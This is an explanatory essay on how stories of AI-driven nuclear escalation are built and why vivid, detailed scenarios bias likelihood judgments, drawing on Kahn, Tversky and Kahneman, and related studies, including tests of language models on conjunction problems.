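# Vivid escalation scenarios and judgments of likelihood in the analysis of AI and nuclear war

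## What is an AI-nuclear escalation scenario?

An AI-nuclear escalation scenario is a story about a possible future in which artificial intelligence helps turn a crisis between nuclear-armed states into a nuclear war. It describes a sequence of linked events in which a small incident occurs at sea or in space, software misreads it or speeds up the response, each side mistakes the other's precautions for preparations to attack, and leaders order a nuclear strike. Military officers, academics and film-makers have produced such stories, including the political scientist James Johnson's account of a war in 2030, the film *Artificial Escalation* and the analyst Ankit Panda's 2026 scenarios of faked warnings.

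The word "scenario" has no settled meaning. Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, found so much confusion in the planning literature that they combined existing definitions instead of adding a new one. An older definition, from the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, fits the AI stories well enough. Kahn, who made the term popular, wrote in 1962 that a scenario is an attempt to describe "some hypothetical sequence of events" in more or less detail, as Galison (2014) recounts in *The Future of Scenarios*.

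*The Machine Beneath* (Price, Walker and Wiley, 2018), written by three US military officers, is a compact example set in the South China Sea on 17 May 2024. At 04:35 a Vietnamese fishing boat collides with a Chinese vessel, which sinks with a classified weapons package on board. China has linked its logistics, power and space systems directly to a military AI, and these systems automatically begin to prepare for trouble. An American AI system detects the activity and warns of a possible Chinese attack, and at 05:15 US leaders order a show of force. The Chinese system interprets the order as preparation for a strike and recommends striking first, which Chinese leaders approve at 05:20. The American system then recommends a limited nuclear strike. By 06:24 millions of people are dead. Neither AI system has the authority to fire a lethal weapon, so people make each of the fatal decisions, within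 minutes and on a machine's advice.

No such war happened on 17 May 2024, but this does little to discredit the story, which was presented as fiction and "creative extrapolation".

### Nuclear command, control and communications

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of systems through which leaders receive warning of an attack and order nuclear use. By some estimates, US NC3 comprises 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). These systems support a decision that belongs to the President. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team behind the first US policy on autonomous weapons, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that the weapons must always work when the President gives a valid order and must never go off without one. This is the central design problem, because a safeguard against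 unauthorised launch can also get in the way of an authorised one. Scharre sees a legitimate case for using AI in NC3, since better detection could give leaders more time, but he also sees serious ways of getting it wrong.

Most current debates concern AI used before a launch order is given, so the typical scenario is about how AI affects the information and options a leader receives. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to bring AI into nuclear command systems to process more information faster. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), Messmer notes that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to keep AI out of launch decisions. Kimball sees a growing consensus behind the same principle, though states have no agreed definitions or means of enforcing it.

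### Four terms for how such a war might begin

**Inadvertent escalation** is a rise in violence that neither side intended. The classic cause is a false alarm. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, thought a real first strike would involve far more than five, and he reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm. Nobody knows what Soviet leaders would have done had Petrov reported an attack, so we can only guess how close the incident came to nuclear war.

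A conventional attack that damages nuclear-related sites can also lead to escalation by provoking nuclear retaliation. Kimball counts an Indian attack during the 2025 war with Pakistan as an attack of this kind, but Pakistan did not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

**Catalytic war** is a war between two states that a third party deliberately sets off. Kahn listed it in 1962 alongside inadvertent war, war by miscalculation and calculated attack. Wohlstetter (2010) gives the First World War as the example in *Herman Kahn*, a compendium of Kahn's writings. Kahn also warned that "arranged accidents" would become more likely as small states acquired nuclear weapons. In a modern version, the third party might be able to start the war without a nuclear weapon, by forging evidence that one rival had attacked the other.

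**Spoofing** means feeding false signals, messages or images to an opponent's sensors, analysts or leaders. A spoofer might simulate radar tracks of missiles that do not exist, or send a commander a fabricated video of a president announcing a strike. The target's equipment can work as designed and still mislead its operators. False signals can also arise by accident, as during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when a US Patriot air-defence battery detected a ballistic missile that was not there, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator brought the battery to "ready", unaware or forgetting that it was in automatic-fire mode, and it launched a missile that shot down a US Navy fighter and killed the pilot. A spoofer would create such a false track deliberately and choose when it appeared.

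**Flash war** is a conflict that escalates through interacting automated systems faster than people can intervene. The name echoes the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average lost nearly 10 percent of its value within minutes. Scharre set out the parallel in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), written for the think tank Center for a New American Security. US regulators at first traced the crash to a single automated sell order, which completed a sale in 20 minutes that would normally have taken hours. By their account, high-frequency trading programs reacted to the order and the price fell rapidly. Others have since disputed this explanation. The US Justice Department indicted a London-based trader in 2015 for manipulating the market with trading algorithms, and independent researchers point to several causes acting together.

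Stock exchanges now have circuit breakers, which halt trading when a price falls too fast. More than 1,000 of them tripped on one day in August 2015. Scharre worries that war has "no arbiter to call 'time out'".

The flash crash is good evidence that competing programs can quickly produce costly results that nobody planned, and that specialists may still disagree about the cause years later. It is weaker evidence about nuclear war, because trading programs buy and sell without human approval, whereas an American nuclear launch requires the President's order. For a flash war to become nuclear, either automated conventional fighting must push leaders into a nuclear decision, or leaders must approve whatever the machine recommends. Price and colleagues mainly chose the second route, and they use the term "flash war" loosely, since people on both sides had a few minutes when they could have refused.

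### Why analysts write stories

Nuclear analysts have almost no past cases from which to estimate the risk of nuclear war. The historian Francis Gavin reduces the record to three numbers, which Scoblic (2023) uses in *The Uncertainty of the Unthinkable*: two atomic bombs dropped in war, nine states with nuclear weapons and zero nuclear wars. AI has also caused no nuclear strikes. Deterrence or luck may explain the absence of nuclear war, and the record is compatible with either. Near misses such as Petrov's add some evidence, but governments guard their nuclear secrets closely, and a future crisis will differ from past ones in important ways.

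Kahn responded to this shortage by inventing the missing cases. He wrote that thermonuclear wars, and most of the crises that might lead to them, are "unexperienced events". Scoblic told the blog Mechanical Dolphin in *The Only Winning Move* (2020) that Kahn borrowed the word "scenario" from the film industry, where it meant the detailed outline of a proposed film. Kahn counted scenarios among his "strange aids to thought".

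Galison lists the advantages Kahn claimed for scenarios. They dramatise possibilities that planners might otherwise overlook, while there is still time to plan. They make analysts deal with details and with how each side's moves affect the other's, which abstract treatments tend to lose. They can cover psychology, politics and military matters together, which mathematical models usually cannot, and they raise awkward questions of principle. Analysts can also rerun real crises, such as Suez or Berlin, with different endings.

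Kahn described scenarios as a source of "ersatz experience". Scoblic (2020), in *Learning from the Future*, explains the idea through the difference between risk and uncertainty. People normally judge a new situation by comparing it with similar ones. When no similar case exists, they face true uncertainty, and a made-up case gives them at least something to compare it with.

Another of Kahn's reasons was that people avoid thinking about wars they do not want. He pointed out that Lloyd's of London was offering odds of 32 to 1 against war in 1939 as late as December 1938, and that ten of twelve European reporters still predicted peace in August 1939. But his *In Defense of Thinking* (1962) also warns that assuming that the worst is inevitable leads to defeatism and inadequate preparation.

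Critics objected early on that none of this made the stories likely. *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, an essay in *Dissent*, complained that Kahn gave no reason to believe any of his scenarios would happen. Shuttleworth, in *Closed System*, thought Kahn had substantiated few of his conclusions. Kahn did not claim to know the odds. In 1965 he wrote that "no one really knows what the probability is that things will go wrong". The objection is fair against anyone who treats a scenario as a forecast, but much weaker against scenarios used as rehearsal, which is how many present-day analysts describe their work. Leo Keay, who runs simulated US-China crises with AI models, writes in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* that the goal is to explore, not to predict.

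### Possible, plausible and probable

Other writers aim for something in between. Johnson, in *Counterfactual thinking & nuclear risk in the digital age*, sets out to construct "imaginative yet realistic scenarios" of a nuclear exchange. "Realistic" here could mean possible, plausible or probable.

An event is possible if nothing we know rules it out. Kahn's basic claim about thermonuclear war was that it might seem highly unlikely, "but it is not impossible". A story is plausible if it is coherent and fits what the reader already believes about weapons, leaders and machines, so the same scenario may convince an admiral but seem absurd to a software engineer. Probability is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely an event is. Forecasters on the platform Metaculus, for example, consistently put the probability of Russian nuclear use in Ukraine in 2023 below 0.5 percent. A story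 of how Russia might use a nuclear weapon there could have been entirely plausible at the time, even if the forecasters were right about the probability.

Probabilities also obey rules that stories do not. The most important one for scenarios is the conjunction rule. The probability that events A and B both happen can never be higher than the probability of either one, because every case in which both happen is also a case in which each one happens.

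To find the probability of a whole sequence, one multiplies along it, using the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The terms with "given" are conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of an event once certain other events have happened. For example, a woman travels to work by train and then by bus. Her train is late on 20 percent of days. When it is late, she misses her bus half the time. When both happen, she misses her morning meeting 60 percent of the time. The probability that all three happen is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.06, or 6 percent. The 0.5 has to be her chance of missing the bus on days when the train is late. Her chance on an average day would be much lower, and using it would make the sequence look less likely than it is.

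She can miss the meeting in other ways. Suppose that oversleeping makes her miss it on 3 percent of days and a closed road on 2 percent. If the routes are independent, the probability that at least one of them occurs is 1 minus the probability that none does:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − 0.06) × (1 − 0.03) × (1 − 0.02) ≈ 0.106

That is nearly 11 percent. Snow might delay the train and close the road on the same morning, so the routes may not be independent, and then the formula isn't exact. The probability must still lie between 6 percent, the figure for the most likely route, and 11 percent, the sum of all three.

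The same arithmetic applies to the scenario of war on 17 May 2024. It could have consisted only of a crisis in the South China Sea that ended in a nuclear exchange. It also includes the collision, the lost weapons package and the automated Chinese preparations because readers need some such account to see how the exchange could come about. Each added step makes the story better by explaining the disaster, but also makes it less probable, because fewer possible futures match it. The additions don't change the probability of nuclear war itself.

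## Why does added detail make a story seem more likely?

People often judge a detailed story to be more probable than its ending alone, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy because it violates the conjunction rule. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) demonstrated it with dozens of problems and more than 3,000 people, including students, doctors and professional forecasters. One problem, about a breakdown in relations between the two nuclear superpowers, closely resembles the stories people now tell about AI and nuclear war.

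### The forecasters in Istanbul

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants at the Second International Congress on Forecasting in Istanbul. Most were analysts employed by companies, universities or research institutes, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A separate group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the superpowers would suspend relations. Everyone answered on a nine-point scale that ran from less than 0.01 percent to 50 percent or more.

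The forecasters who read only about the suspension gave it a 0.14 percent probability on average. Those who read about Poland gave the invasion and the suspension together a 0.47 percent probability, more than three times as high. Both figures are geometric means, which are less sensitive to a few very high answers than ordinary averages are.

The two figures cannot both be right, because they break the conjunction rule. The error is also larger than the gap between them, since relations might have collapsed for other reasons, such as a shot-down airliner. If 0.14 percent was right for a suspension of any kind, and half of all possible suspensions would have come with an invasion of Poland, the figure for an invasion and a suspension together should have been 0.07 percent. The forecasters' answer was nearly seven times that.

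The same forecasters also answered a question about oil. Three months earlier, in April 1982, 245 students at the University of British Columbia had answered a question about a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people. One version covered any such flood in North America, without naming a cause, and the other covered only a flood caused by an earthquake in California.

| Event in 1983 | Event alone | Named cause | Event with that cause |
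|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | 0.14% | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
| Flood drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | Earthquake in California | 3.1% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30 percent | 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |

Tversky and Kahneman suspected that the gap for oil was fairly small because people who imagine Americans burning 30 percent less oil already think of high prices, so mentioning them in the question added little.

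Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so no individual gave contradictory answers. Tversky and Kahneman therefore call the mismatch between groups a "conjunction error" and reserve "fallacy" for people who compare the two statements directly and still judge the longer one more likely. They also point out that people in ordinary life, like the forecasters in Istanbul, usually see only one version. An official who reads a scenario about a war over Taiwan, for example, will rarely also be asked how likely any war over Taiwan is.

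The experiment does not show which group was further from the truth. The lower figure may have been too low, the higher one too high, or both. Because the problems were designed to provoke errors, they also provide little evidence of how often such errors happen in practice.

### From a named cause to a higher number

In Tversky and Kahneman's explanation, a forecaster who reads only about a suspension of relations has to think of a reason for it, and may not think of a good one. Mentioning the invasion supplies a reason and makes the suspension easy to picture. The forecaster then naturally judges how likely a suspension would be if the Soviet Union did invade. This conditional probability is high, but the forecaster was asked for the probability of both events together, which also depends on how unlikely the invasion is. The forecaster adjusts the estimate down from the conditional probability,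 but not by enough, because that figure acts as an anchor, a starting value that biases the final estimate towards it.

Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose a forecaster would put the invasion at 0.2 percent and a suspension after an invasion at 40 percent:

P(invasion and suspension) = 0.002 × 0.40 = 0.0008, or 0.08 percent

A forecaster who starts at 40 percent and works downwards could easily stop at 0.5 percent and feel cautious because they had cut their first estimate by a factor of 80.

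Tversky and Kahneman used a question about heart attacks to test whether a link between two events leads people to judge both together more likely than one alone. They told 115 students about a Mr F., whom researchers had picked at random from a health survey of men of all ages. The students were asked whether it was more probable that Mr F. had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. Although both statements were on the same page, 58 percent wrongly chose the second. Another 90 students read a version in which Mr F. had had a heart attack and a Mr G., an unrelated man, was over 55. This removed the connection between the two parts without changing the probability of either, and errors fell to 29 percent. The connection therefore accounts for about half of the errors, and something else must explain the rest.

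The evidence for an anchor comes from a further version of the question, which asked for percentages. Of 147 students, 65 percent gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had a heart attack. A new group, asked what percentage of the men over 55 had had a heart attack, gave an average of 59 percent. The students who made the error gave an average of 45 percent, which counts against the simplest explanation, that they misread the question as this one. The lower average is what one would expect if people start from the figure for men over 55 and adjust it too little. This evidence is not conclusive, because a mixture of students who misread the question and others who went wrong in some other way could produce the same average.

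Adding a motive has a similar effect to adding a cause. In another problem, 171 students read about John P., a meek but secretive man of 42 who owned an import-export company and had a conviction for smuggling precious stones and metals, including uranium. The police were investigating him again, and the students ranked four possible findings from most to least probable. One finding was that he had killed an employee, and for half of the students it included the motive "to prevent him from talking to the police". The version with the motive excludes killings in revenge or self-defence, so it can only be less probable. Yet 50 percent of the students who read it ranked it above the finding that John P. was a drug addict, compared with 23 percent of those who read about the killing alone.

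From this and similar problems, Tversky and Kahneman concluded that stating a cause or motive tends to make an event seem more likely when that cause or motive is a reasonable explanation of the event, seems fairly likely in its own right, and isn't something people would think of as soon as they heard the outcome. The automated Chinese preparations in *The Machine Beneath* fit this description well. They explain why American leaders order a show of force, armed forces really are automating their logistics, and few readers would have thought of a supply system as the start of a nuclear war.

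### Ease of imagining and confidence in a story

Kahneman and Tversky used the term "simulation heuristic" for judging how likely an outcome is by how easily one can imagine events that lead to it. It is related to the availability heuristic, which relies on how easily examples come to mind, but here the person constructs the example instead of remembering it. In a written scenario, the author has already done most of the construction, so how likely the outcome seems to the reader depends partly on how well the author writes.

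The illusion of validity is a related error about confidence. In *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, the political scientist McDermott (2026) describes it as a tendency to overestimate how well one can predict an outcome from data, especially when the data appear to form a coherent story. In the standard example, job interviewers stay confident in their impressions of candidates even when they know the research showing how poorly such impressions predict performance. The simulation heuristic can lead an analyst to put the probability of war at 5 percent when it should be 1 percent, while the illusion of validity makes the analyst too confident in the estimate, whether or not it is correct.

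McDermott thinks this matters for nuclear deterrence because accurate information about an adversary is often incomplete and hard to fit together, while a tidy account of the adversary's intentions takes less effort to believe. A leader can use such an account to justify an attack, and promoters of a new military technology can use one to sell it. She expects the problem to be worst under rulers who face few institutional checks and choose advisers for their loyalty, since nobody around them is likely to question the story. This is an inference from general psychology, and her political examples do not test it. For instance, Donald Trump's reliance on personal meetings to judge Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un could show a preference for first-hand experience as easily as a weakness for coherent stories.

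McDermott's most direct evidence is an experiment on nuclear war that Scott Plous published in 1989. By her account, people thought a nuclear war that followed a conflict between the Soviet Union and NATO was more likely than a nuclear war in general. This is the same pattern as the Istanbul result. However, Plous presented his study as a demonstration of anchoring, so it doesn't cleanly show that a coherent story makes an event seem more likely.

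### Does "probable" mean "plausible"?

The most famous problem in the 1983 paper is about a woman named Linda rather than a forecast. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 students whether it was more probable that she was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85 percent chose the feminist bank teller. When the description said only that she was a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone followed the conjunction rule and chose "bank teller".

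Adding that a bank worker is a feminist makes the story seem more likely because the detail fits the description given of her, even though being a feminist does not cause anyone to work in a bank. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this effect to representativeness, which is how closely something resembles one's idea of it. Details in a war story can also work this way, for instance when they show a hostile government behaving as the reader expects hostile governments to behave.

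Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argue that many people who choose the feminist bank teller have made no mistake. "Probable" has several everyday meanings, and one dictionary they consulted lists "credible", as in "a credible story", as a sense of "likely". If "probable" is meant mathematically, the description of Linda is useless, because anyone is at least as probable to be a bank teller as to be a feminist bank teller. People normally assume that a questioner tells them things for a reason, so they look for a meaning of "probable" that makes the description relevant, such as "plausible".

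Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, then asked them to explain the word "probability" to an imaginary person who spoke little German. Fifteen of the 18 had broken the conjunction rule. Only seven of the students' 39 paraphrases were mathematical. This suggests that the students often understood the word in a nonmathematical sense, but they explained it after answering, so some may have been making sense of an answer they had already given.

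Hertwig and Gigerenzer found stronger evidence by changing the wording of the question. They described 200 women who resembled Linda and asked one group how many were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers. Only 13 percent broke the rule. A second group read about the same women but estimated the probability that one of them, picked at random, was a bank teller, and the probability that she was a feminist bank teller. In that group, 67 percent broke the rule. The groups had only 23 and 24 people, but the difference is too large to ignore.

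If this account is right, a reader who calls a flash-war story "quite probable" may mean only that it is coherent. In that case the reader has not made a logical error, but a defence minister who took the remark as an estimate of risk would be misled.

Tversky and Kahneman had foreseen an objection of this kind and designed an experiment that avoided the word "probability" altogether. They described a die with four green faces and two red ones, to be rolled 20 times. Participants chose one of three sequences of greens (G) and reds (R), and would win $25 if it appeared on successive rolls:

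1. RGRRR
2. GRGRRR
3. GRRRRR

The second sequence, GRGRRR, is the first, RGRRR, with an extra G at the front, so anyone who wins with the second would also have won with the first. The probability of RGRRR on any five given rolls is 2/243, or about 0.8 percent. The extra green multiplies this by two thirds, so the probability of GRGRRR on six given rolls is about 0.5 percent. But two thirds of the die's faces are green, and GRGRRR has a larger share of greens, so it looks more like something the die would produce. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65 percent bet on GRGRRR, as did 62 percent of those who only imagined the bet.

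Hertwig and Gigerenzer reply that people may still have misread the question as a bet on the number of greens and reds in any order. On that reading the popular choice would have been correct, because two greens in six rolls have a probability of about 8 percent and one green in five rolls about 4 percent. This is possible, but the instructions described a sequence appearing on successive rolls. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 88 other students an argument for the shorter sequence and another based on the proportion of greens, 76 percent correctly chose the first. If people can recognize the right argument when they see it, those who miss it on their own are probably making a real error.

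Critics have also suggested that people take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman checked a similar possibility with doctors, who ranked the symptoms a patient might have. On average, 91 percent of the rankings put a combination of a typical and an untypical symptom above the untypical one alone. These rankings would have been reasonable if the doctors had assumed that a single symptom meant that symptom and no other. But 60 of the 62 who answered a question about this said they had not assumed it.

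Neither reinterpretation fits the Istanbul experiment very well. The forecasters who estimated a suspension of relations never saw the version that mentioned Poland, so they had no cue to read their own question as "a suspension without an invasion". They also answered in percentages, and professional forecasters choosing between 0.1 and 0.5 percent presumably know they are estimating a chance.

### Later replications

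Hertwig and Kahneman later tested their disagreement together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and published the results in 2001. In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) preregistered their plans and repeated that work with 1,032 people recruited online. Every question asked for a number out of 100 people, the wording that had nearly removed the error in Hertwig and Gigerenzer's research, but this time each participant saw only one version.

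The effect returned when some participants estimated that about 10 in 100 people like Linda were bank tellers, while others estimated that about 19 in 100 were "bank tellers and feminists". Some critics had suspected that people read this phrase as meaning bank tellers plus feminists, a larger group than bank tellers alone. So the researchers also tried "bank tellers and are feminists", and the average estimate was about 20 in 100.

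The result was different for a second character, James, who came from a bohemian family, dropped out of college and travelled to Asia to learn crafts. Participants estimated that about 18 in 100 people like him were Republicans and about 15 in 100 were Republicans and artists, which is consistent with the conjunction rule. An extra detail that suits a character does not always raise the estimate, and Chandrashekar and colleagues conclude that the effect may depend on context.

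Whether people see one version or both seems to matter a great deal. Hertwig and Gigerenzer found the same contrast when they asked about seven-letter words in a passage of 2,000 words. One group guessed that 425 of them ended in "-ing", while another guessed that 212 had "n" as the sixth letter, although every word of the first kind is also of the second kind. Among people who answered both questions, only 26 percent guessed that the first kind was more common. Hertwig and Gigerenzer take this as a reason to distrust comparisons between groups, since each question brings its own context to mind. For the study of scenarios, however, it is a reason to use them, because someone reading a single war story also sees only one version and has nothing to compare it with.

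### Treating each detail as a cost

In *Burdensome Details*, the AI researcher Yudkowsky (2007) argues that the Istanbul forecasters should have noticed the word "and" and cut their estimate sharply because of it, in this case by a factor of at least four. Telling them to compare the story with its ending would not have helped, because they did not know about the comparison.

He suggests measuring the cost of each claim in bits, where one bit halves the probability:

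cost in bits = −log₂ P

If two independent claims have probabilities of 1 in 2 and 1 in 16, the probability that both are true is 1 in 32. People intuitively tend to average the two probabilities instead of multiplying them, so adding a plausible claim to an implausible one makes the story seem more likely. In an experiment that Yudkowsky describes, 68 percent of participants thought President Reagan was more likely to both support unwed mothers and cut support to local governments than to support unwed mothers. The cut seemed typical of Reagan, so it made the combination seem more likely.

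Yudkowsky warns that evidence for one part of a story does not support the whole story. He imagines a futurist who describes a war fought with nanotechnology, in which China rejects an international control agreement and an arms race follows. A listener should ask how the futurist knows that China will be the country that rejects it. Good evidence that arms races are dangerous would not answer that question.

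However, lowering a story's probability equally for every added detail would be too crude, because the reduction should depend on how likely each detail is given the ones before it. If two countries suspend relations, their ambassadors will almost certainly go home, so adding this to the story barely lowers its probability. A reader who commented on the essay also pointed out that people who describe a detailed future usually mean "something like this will happen". Marking down such a story for its exact details would penalize the author for a prediction they didn't make.

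### Did the question about Poland contain useful information?

Another reader of *Burdensome Details* defended the forecasters. If an invasion of Poland was the only likely cause of a suspension, and nobody would have thought of it without a prompt, the forecasters who read about Poland learned something from the question. They could reasonably give a higher probability than colleagues who hadn't thought of an invasion.

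A further comment illustrates this with a very long number and one of its factors, but a short number works too. Suppose someone has ten seconds to judge whether 8,633 is a product of smaller whole numbers, and puts the chance at 70 percent. Someone else who is told that 8,633 equals 89 times 97 can do the multiplication and be certain. The more detailed statement rightly gets the higher probability because the detail provides a way to check it.

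The reply, also from a commenter, is that the forecasters still made a mistake. If the probability of an invasion followed by a suspension was 0.47 percent, the probability of a suspension for any reason was at least as high, and the group that put it at 0.14 percent had overlooked an important route. Under this defence, the error was a failure of imagination by that group rather than faulty reasoning by the other.

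Some of the 1983 evidence supports the defence. Stating a motive raises estimates when the motive is not obvious, as expected if it gives people new information. The small gap in the oil question also fits this explanation. But new information cannot explain the results of the heart-attack problem or the dice, where each person saw every option. Both processes probably contribute, but their effects cannot be separated using the Istanbul figures.

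Someone who had never considered forged warnings may learn from a scenario about AI and nuclear war that one could start a war, and may reasonably raise their estimate of how likely nuclear war is in general. But it would be a mistake for them to think that a war started by a forged warning is more likely than a nuclear war of any kind. Asking the same person for both estimates, one after the other, is an easy way to check whether the story has informed or misled them.

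Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were still useful because they could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome was feasible and help to set limits on its probability. But they warned that using scenarios as the main tool for judging probability "can be highly misleading". A lawyer can strengthen a case by guessing at a motive, and a political analyst can improve a scenario by adding plausible causes and typical consequences. These additions make the story more coherent, but they can only lower its probability. They also warned that people who rely on scenarios may underrate an outcome that could come about in many different ways, each of them unlikely, because scenarios favour outcomes that a single chain of likely steps produces.

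Hertwig and Gigerenzer quote the researcher Kanwisher, who suggested in 1989 that the conjunction fallacy might help explain recurring bad arguments about US security. Kanwisher thought that planners had paid too much attention to "the most extreme scenarios" and too little to duller but more likely ones. Hertwig and Gigerenzer doubt that the laboratory results justify so much concern, because they attribute many of the errors to the word "probability".

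### Conjunction errors in AI models

Analysts now use language models to simulate crises, so it matters whether the models make the same errors. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested models on 50 English items and found that Gemini Flash 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 never violated the conjunction rule. Claude Haiku 4.5 violated it 5 percent of the time and Mistral Large 10 percent. The students who read about Linda violated it far more often, although the problems were different.

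Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, tested Jev, an AI model that makes quick decisions for other software. Jev answered the original conjunction problem correctly in all 500 attempts. But when the researchers wrote a new version with the same structure, about a person who has a certain occupation and may also belong to an activist group, Jev got it wrong in all 500 attempts, with an average confidence of about 95 percent. They also collected 15,000 answers to 30 conjunction problems, and Jev broke the conjunction rule in 54 percent of those answers. Its accuracy varied greatly with the wording and the order of the options.

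The contrast suggests that Jev had learned the answer to a famous problem without learning the rule behind it. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) contains a similar case from OpenAI's older model o1. The altered problem states that Linda is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or active in the feminist movement. The model chose bank teller, which is the correct answer to the original problem but wrong for this version.

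Jev returns choices and probabilities instead of text, so it could not draft a war scenario, and its error rate is little evidence about the models that can. But an analyst who wants to know whether a model can judge its own scenarios should test it on new problems, with the options in more than one order. A correct answer to the Linda problem is very little evidence of that ability, because the problem has been in print since 1983.

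## Do vivid or recent events distort estimates of nuclear danger?

Vivid and recent events can distort estimates of nuclear danger in either direction. A war in the news makes nuclear use easy to think about and can push estimates up, while eighty years without a nuclear attack can push them down. Psychologists explain both effects with the availability heuristic, judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. There is good evidence that people use this heuristic, but much less evidence that it determines what they believe about nuclear war.

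### How availability differs from the conjunction fallacy

Tversky and Kahneman introduced the heuristic in *Availability* (1973). In one experiment, they asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common as the third letter, but 105 people thought that most of them were more common as the first. Words that begin with K are easier to think of than words with K in third place, and people apparently took this ease as a sign of frequency.

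In another experiment, people heard a list of 39 names, 19 of famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Afterwards, 80 of the 99 listeners wrongly said that the sex with the famous names had more names on the list.

The heuristic usually works, because common things tend to be easier to remember. It fails when something other than frequency, such as fame or news coverage, makes an example memorable.

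The conjunction fallacy is an inconsistency between two judgments, so we can detect it without knowing the true probability. Availability is harder to detect because it can distort a single estimate without creating an inconsistency. Suppose an official puts the chance of nuclear war in the coming year at 5 percent during a crisis and at 1 percent a year later. The official may have been swayed by the headlines, or may have correctly recognised that the danger had passed.

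Availability bias and conjunction errors can also occur together, as in the question about words ending in "-ing", where availability produces a conjunction error. But they need different remedies. Comparing someone's probability estimates for a story and for its ending exposes a conjunction error. It may not reveal availability bias, because someone preoccupied with a recent crisis may overestimate both probabilities and still be consistent.

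### Does imagining an outcome make it seem more likely?

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978) describes an experiment John Carroll ran just before the 1976 US presidential election. He asked some participants to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. Each group rated the candidate it had imagined winning as more likely to win than the other group did. Carroll found a similar effect when people imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team.

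The election was close, so a small influence could easily change a prediction. The odds of nuclear war in a given year are much further from even. Nuclear war is also much harder to imagine than an election result, and this difference may matter more.

In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues told students about an invented illness that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some students read about symptoms that were easy to imagine, such as headaches and muscle pain, while others read about symptoms that were hard to imagine, such as an inflamed liver and a vague sense of disorientation. Students who imagined the easy symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease, but those who struggled to imagine the hard ones thought it less likely. Asking readers to imagine an escalation scenario they find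 hard to picture could therefore make them less worried.

In *Thinking the Unthinkable* (1989), Scott Plous reported asking more than 2,000 people between 1985 and 1987 how likely a nuclear war was. Before giving an estimate, some said whether the chance was higher or lower than 1 percent, while others said whether it was higher or lower than 90 or 99 percent. People who started with 1 percent gave lower estimates than people who saw no number, and those who started with a high number gave higher ones. The starting number acted as an anchor even though it contained no information about the likelihood of nuclear war.

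Plous then tried to weaken the anchor. In one version, participants considered seven ways a nuclear war might begin, including an accidental launch and an escalating conflict in the Middle East. In another, they imagined in detail what a nuclear war would be like. Neither exercise removed the anchor's effect. Careful thought about scenarios may therefore fail to correct a bad starting number, and a figure printed in a scenario, or in the question that follows it, may influence readers more than the events in the story do.

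### The film *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. About 100 million people watched it. If vivid images strongly affect how likely people think nuclear war is, the broadcast should have changed viewers' estimates.

Adams and colleagues surveyed Americans just before and just after the broadcast of *The Day After* and found very little change in opinion (*Before and After The Day After: The Unexpected Results of a Televised Drama*, 1986). Other quick polls also suggested that the film had little effect, and newspapers reported this widely. Schofield and Pavelchak argued in *The Day After: The Impact of a Media Event* (1985) that this conclusion was premature, because broad questions about policy could miss real changes in viewers, such as what they expected a nuclear war to be like or how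 willing they were to do something about it.

*The Day After* begins with a crisis over Berlin but spends most of its time on the attack and the suffering that follows. It gives viewers much more information about how terrible a nuclear war would be than about how likely one is, so a reasonable viewer could leave horrified but with the same estimate of that likelihood.

The researchers also had little control over the film's publicity or over who chose to watch. ABC and the newspapers had discussed the film for weeks, so the people interviewed "before" it had already heard a great deal about nuclear war. A small change in these surveys is therefore weak evidence that the film and its publicity together had no effect, though it does count against a large effect from two hours of frightening images.

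### Vividness persuades less than people expect

*Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect* (Taylor and Thompson, 1982) reviewed the laboratory research on vividness. The experiments compared vivid and dull versions of the same message, for instance by using concrete instead of abstract language or by adding photographs. Most found no difference in how much the two versions changed people's minds.

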